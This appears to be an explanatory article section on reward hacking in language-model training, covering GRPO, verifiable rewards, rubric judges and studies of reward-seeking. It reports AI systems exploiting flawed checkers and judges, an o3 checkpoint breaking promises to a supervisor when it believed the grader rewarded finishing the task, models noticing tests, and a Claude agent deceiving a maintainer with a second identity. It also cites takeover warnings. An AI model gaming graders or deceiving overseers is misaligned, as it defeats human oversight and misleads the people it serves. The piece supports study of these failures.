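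The loss did make a difference. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, kept the divergence lower, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no over-optimisation. These experiments used an AI judge and fairly small models, but they make it hard to blame over-optimisation on PPO, since limited comparisons and strong optimisation are enough to cause it.

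### AI judges and written principles

Another option is to keep the training method but have a language model judge the responses instead of human labellers. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, gives the judging model a written set of principles to follow.

Using an AI judge should remove several of the human problems described earlier. It can read a 5,000-token passage in full, doesn't get tired, and applies the same written standard to every comparison. Developers can also revise the standard and judge everything again in a day or so, instead of retraining dozens of people. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that AI feedback changes the source of the gap between the reward and what people want but doesn't close it. The policy now learns from one model's approximation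 of human values, including that model's blind spots.

Some of those biases are worse than people's, such as GPT-4's preference for emojis and links. A single judge also makes the same mistake every time, so asking it again won't help much.

Written principles don't reliably correct this. In September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues had three open models rank responses using Anthropic's principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. Gemma 3 12B still tended to rank sycophantic responses higher. Sycophancy had almost no effect on Qwen3 14B's rankings and tended to lower a response's rank with GPT-OSS 20B, so the result depends on the model doing the ranking as well as on the principles.

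Scoring each behaviour separately can also keep a bias in the labels out of the reward. The team deliberately added gender bias to preference labels for job recommendations. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the policy, but rewards built from the separate scores passed on very little. One of those scores measured whether a response treated men and women differently, but not which group it favoured, so the reward could penalise unequal treatment but could not directly encourage the stereotype. This protects against a bias only if the other scores aren't also correlated with it.

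### GRPO: the same reward without a value network

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, changes only how the policy learns from its rewards. PPO needs a value network to predict how well a response should do. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average instead. If the responses earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the advantage of response $i$ is

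$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}$$

For rewards of 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.59, so the advantages are 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, regardless of how much each token contributed to the reward.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that only the relative sizes of the gaps matter. If all four rewards were a hundred times closer together, the advantages would be identical. This should help when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all of the policy's responses, but it also magnifies random score differences between equally good answers.

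GRPO saves memory and avoids errors in the value network's predictions, but it doesn't correct errors in the reward. If the reward model scores a confident falsehood highest in the group, that response gets the largest advantage. This fits the study of worst-case regret, where the gold reward peaked under GRPO much as it did under PPO.

### Rewards checked by programs

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks each answer and returns a reward, often just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code with unit tests, formal proofs, facts that can be looked up in a database, and games as suitable tasks. According to *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), RLVR has driven the recent progress of reasoning models.

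A program that compares a number with the correct answer does not score length, flattery or tone, so these biases cannot directly affect the reward. The *Guide* goes further and says that hacking a flawed reward model is impossible because there is no reward model. The only remaining failure it names is that an answer may pass the check without being correct.

That exception covers many cases, including the two-test reward that Wen and colleagues used for programming. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found realistic bugs that made checkers for mathematics, code and tool calls accept whole families of wrong answers. In controlled tests, optimisation exploited these bugs to get high rewards for incorrect work. The paper recommends attacking a checker with unusual inputs before training starts, as software engineers do with other programs.

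*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* measured the damage from flawed checkers by training a four-billion-parameter policy against seven deliberately weakened ones while an exact checker scored the same responses. With one lenient checker, the policy earned less true reward than a policy trained on the exact checker in every repeat of the experiment, and the difference was statistically significant in most repeats. A second lenient checker produced an even worse result. This measurement was possible because a program could apply the tasks' rules perfectly, which is unusual in practice.

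Combining a program with an AI judge can bring back reward hacking. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, used the benchmark's checker as a training reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which caused the language model handling the less exact part of the check to accept wrong answers. Adding a check on style stopped this.

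Even an exact checker usually tests only the final answer. Wang, Tian and colleagues note that a lucky guess with invented reasoning therefore gets the same reward as a valid argument. Programs also can't check most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted, such as stories, advertisements and brainstorming.

### Rubrics

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks without a single right answer. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model decides whether a response meets each of them. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for the correct dose and 2 for advice on when to see a doctor. A response that meets only the first and third criteria gets a reward of $7/10=0.7$. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks that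 a program can't check.

People can read a rubric and correct it, which they can't do with a reward model's parameters. But a policy can exploit either the judge or the rubric, and Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two separately. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical and science questions. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 76–83% of criteria, or GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed on 92%. At regular intervals, they looked at criteria the policy had just begun to satisfy according to the judge, and measured how often the whole panel disagreed:

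| Judge during training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

With the weaker judge, the reward kept rising throughout training, but by the end most of the apparent new progress was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked and then lost a quarter of its gains, while the one trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

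The judges made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave credit when a response met only part of a criterion, when it implied something without stating it, or when it was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in almost the same proportions.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness dropped by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

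Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A policy can therefore score higher by writing more. Its answers did get longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, each setting had only one training run, and the panel consisted of language models, which may have their own biases about length. But to explain this result, those biases would have to favour short answers, and language models usually favour long ones.

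*Rubric Dropout* proposes a low-overhead countermeasure. It removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't exploit a fixed list. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the comparison within a GRPO group fair. This improved a stronger judge's ratings on unfamiliar tests. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training. The two approaches address different problems, since randomly dropping criteria can't add missing ones.

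### When behaviour depends on the grader

In all these cases, the policy gets a high reward for an answer that is worse than it looks. A policy can also give good answers for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research published in July, calls a model reward-seeking if it represents whatever scores its work and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. Such a model behaves just like one that follows its developers' intentions as long as the grader rewards what they want.

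To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. They didn't state a grader's preference in the prompt because models often suspect that such statements are part of a test. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one behaviour and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite, while in the other's, the two preferences were reversed. If each copy then favours the behaviour its documents described the grader as rewarding, the model is following the grader.

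They applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, taken before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the rates of broken promises:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
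|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted, even when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. On 14 coding tests, the model also increasingly sided with the grader during training, even on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use. Its preferences between users, leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. So training seems to have increased its attention to the grader in particular, rather than its obedience in general.

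The method passed two checks. It correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please users, graders or leadership. It also measured an average effect of 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat, compared with 33 in the original. But the main results come from a single training run, mostly concern coding, and don't show how the released o3 behaves after safety training.

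A better grader may not solve this problem, since a reward-seeking model also scores well with a good grader. It would behave differently from a model that does the task as intended only when the grader is absent or wrong. Collecting new comparisons, the remedy Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, has the same limitation.

Christiano has since become much more worried about such failures. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises part of the warning as AI systems learning to game the process that grades them. In Christiano's example, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation, then created a second identity to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The example shows an agent deceiving people to complete a task, but it doesn't show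 that training on grades caused the deception. The o3 experiment is better evidence on that point.

Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that Christiano also said that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested", and that they already adjust to what they think an evaluator is looking for. That would make reward-seeking hard to detect with ordinary tests. In an interview the same month, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarised Christiano's view as follows: better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control.

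### What remains of the 2022 recipe

Open-weight developers describe their training in enough detail to compare it with InstructGPT's. Olmo 3's reasoning model, from 2025, still has three stages after pretraining, but with different contents:

| Part of the pipeline | InstructGPT | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Written by contractors | Written by other language models |
| Comparisons | Rankings by labellers | A strong model's answers paired with a weaker model's |
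| Training on comparisons | A reward model, then PPO | DPO |
| Reward in reinforcement learning | The reward model's score | Mostly checks of correct answers |

Supervised fine-tuning is the part of the pipeline that has lasted best. The open models Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 all go through it before any preference training. The reference policy also remains, since DPO measures every change against it and the standard objective for verifiable rewards still includes a KL penalty for moving away from it. Olmo 3 largely replaces human comparisons and PPO with other methods.

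The evidence is less direct for closed models. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o still used human feedback, combining several reward signals that included one based on users' ratings. The o3 checkpoints show that OpenAI ran reinforcement learning for capabilities before safety training. Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

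*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes OpenAI's attempt to also use reinforcement learning against the problems it can cause. The paper acknowledges that reinforcement learning can introduce unexpected misalignment through reward hacking and deception. It tests whether rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic situations leads a model to behave well in situations it was never trained on.
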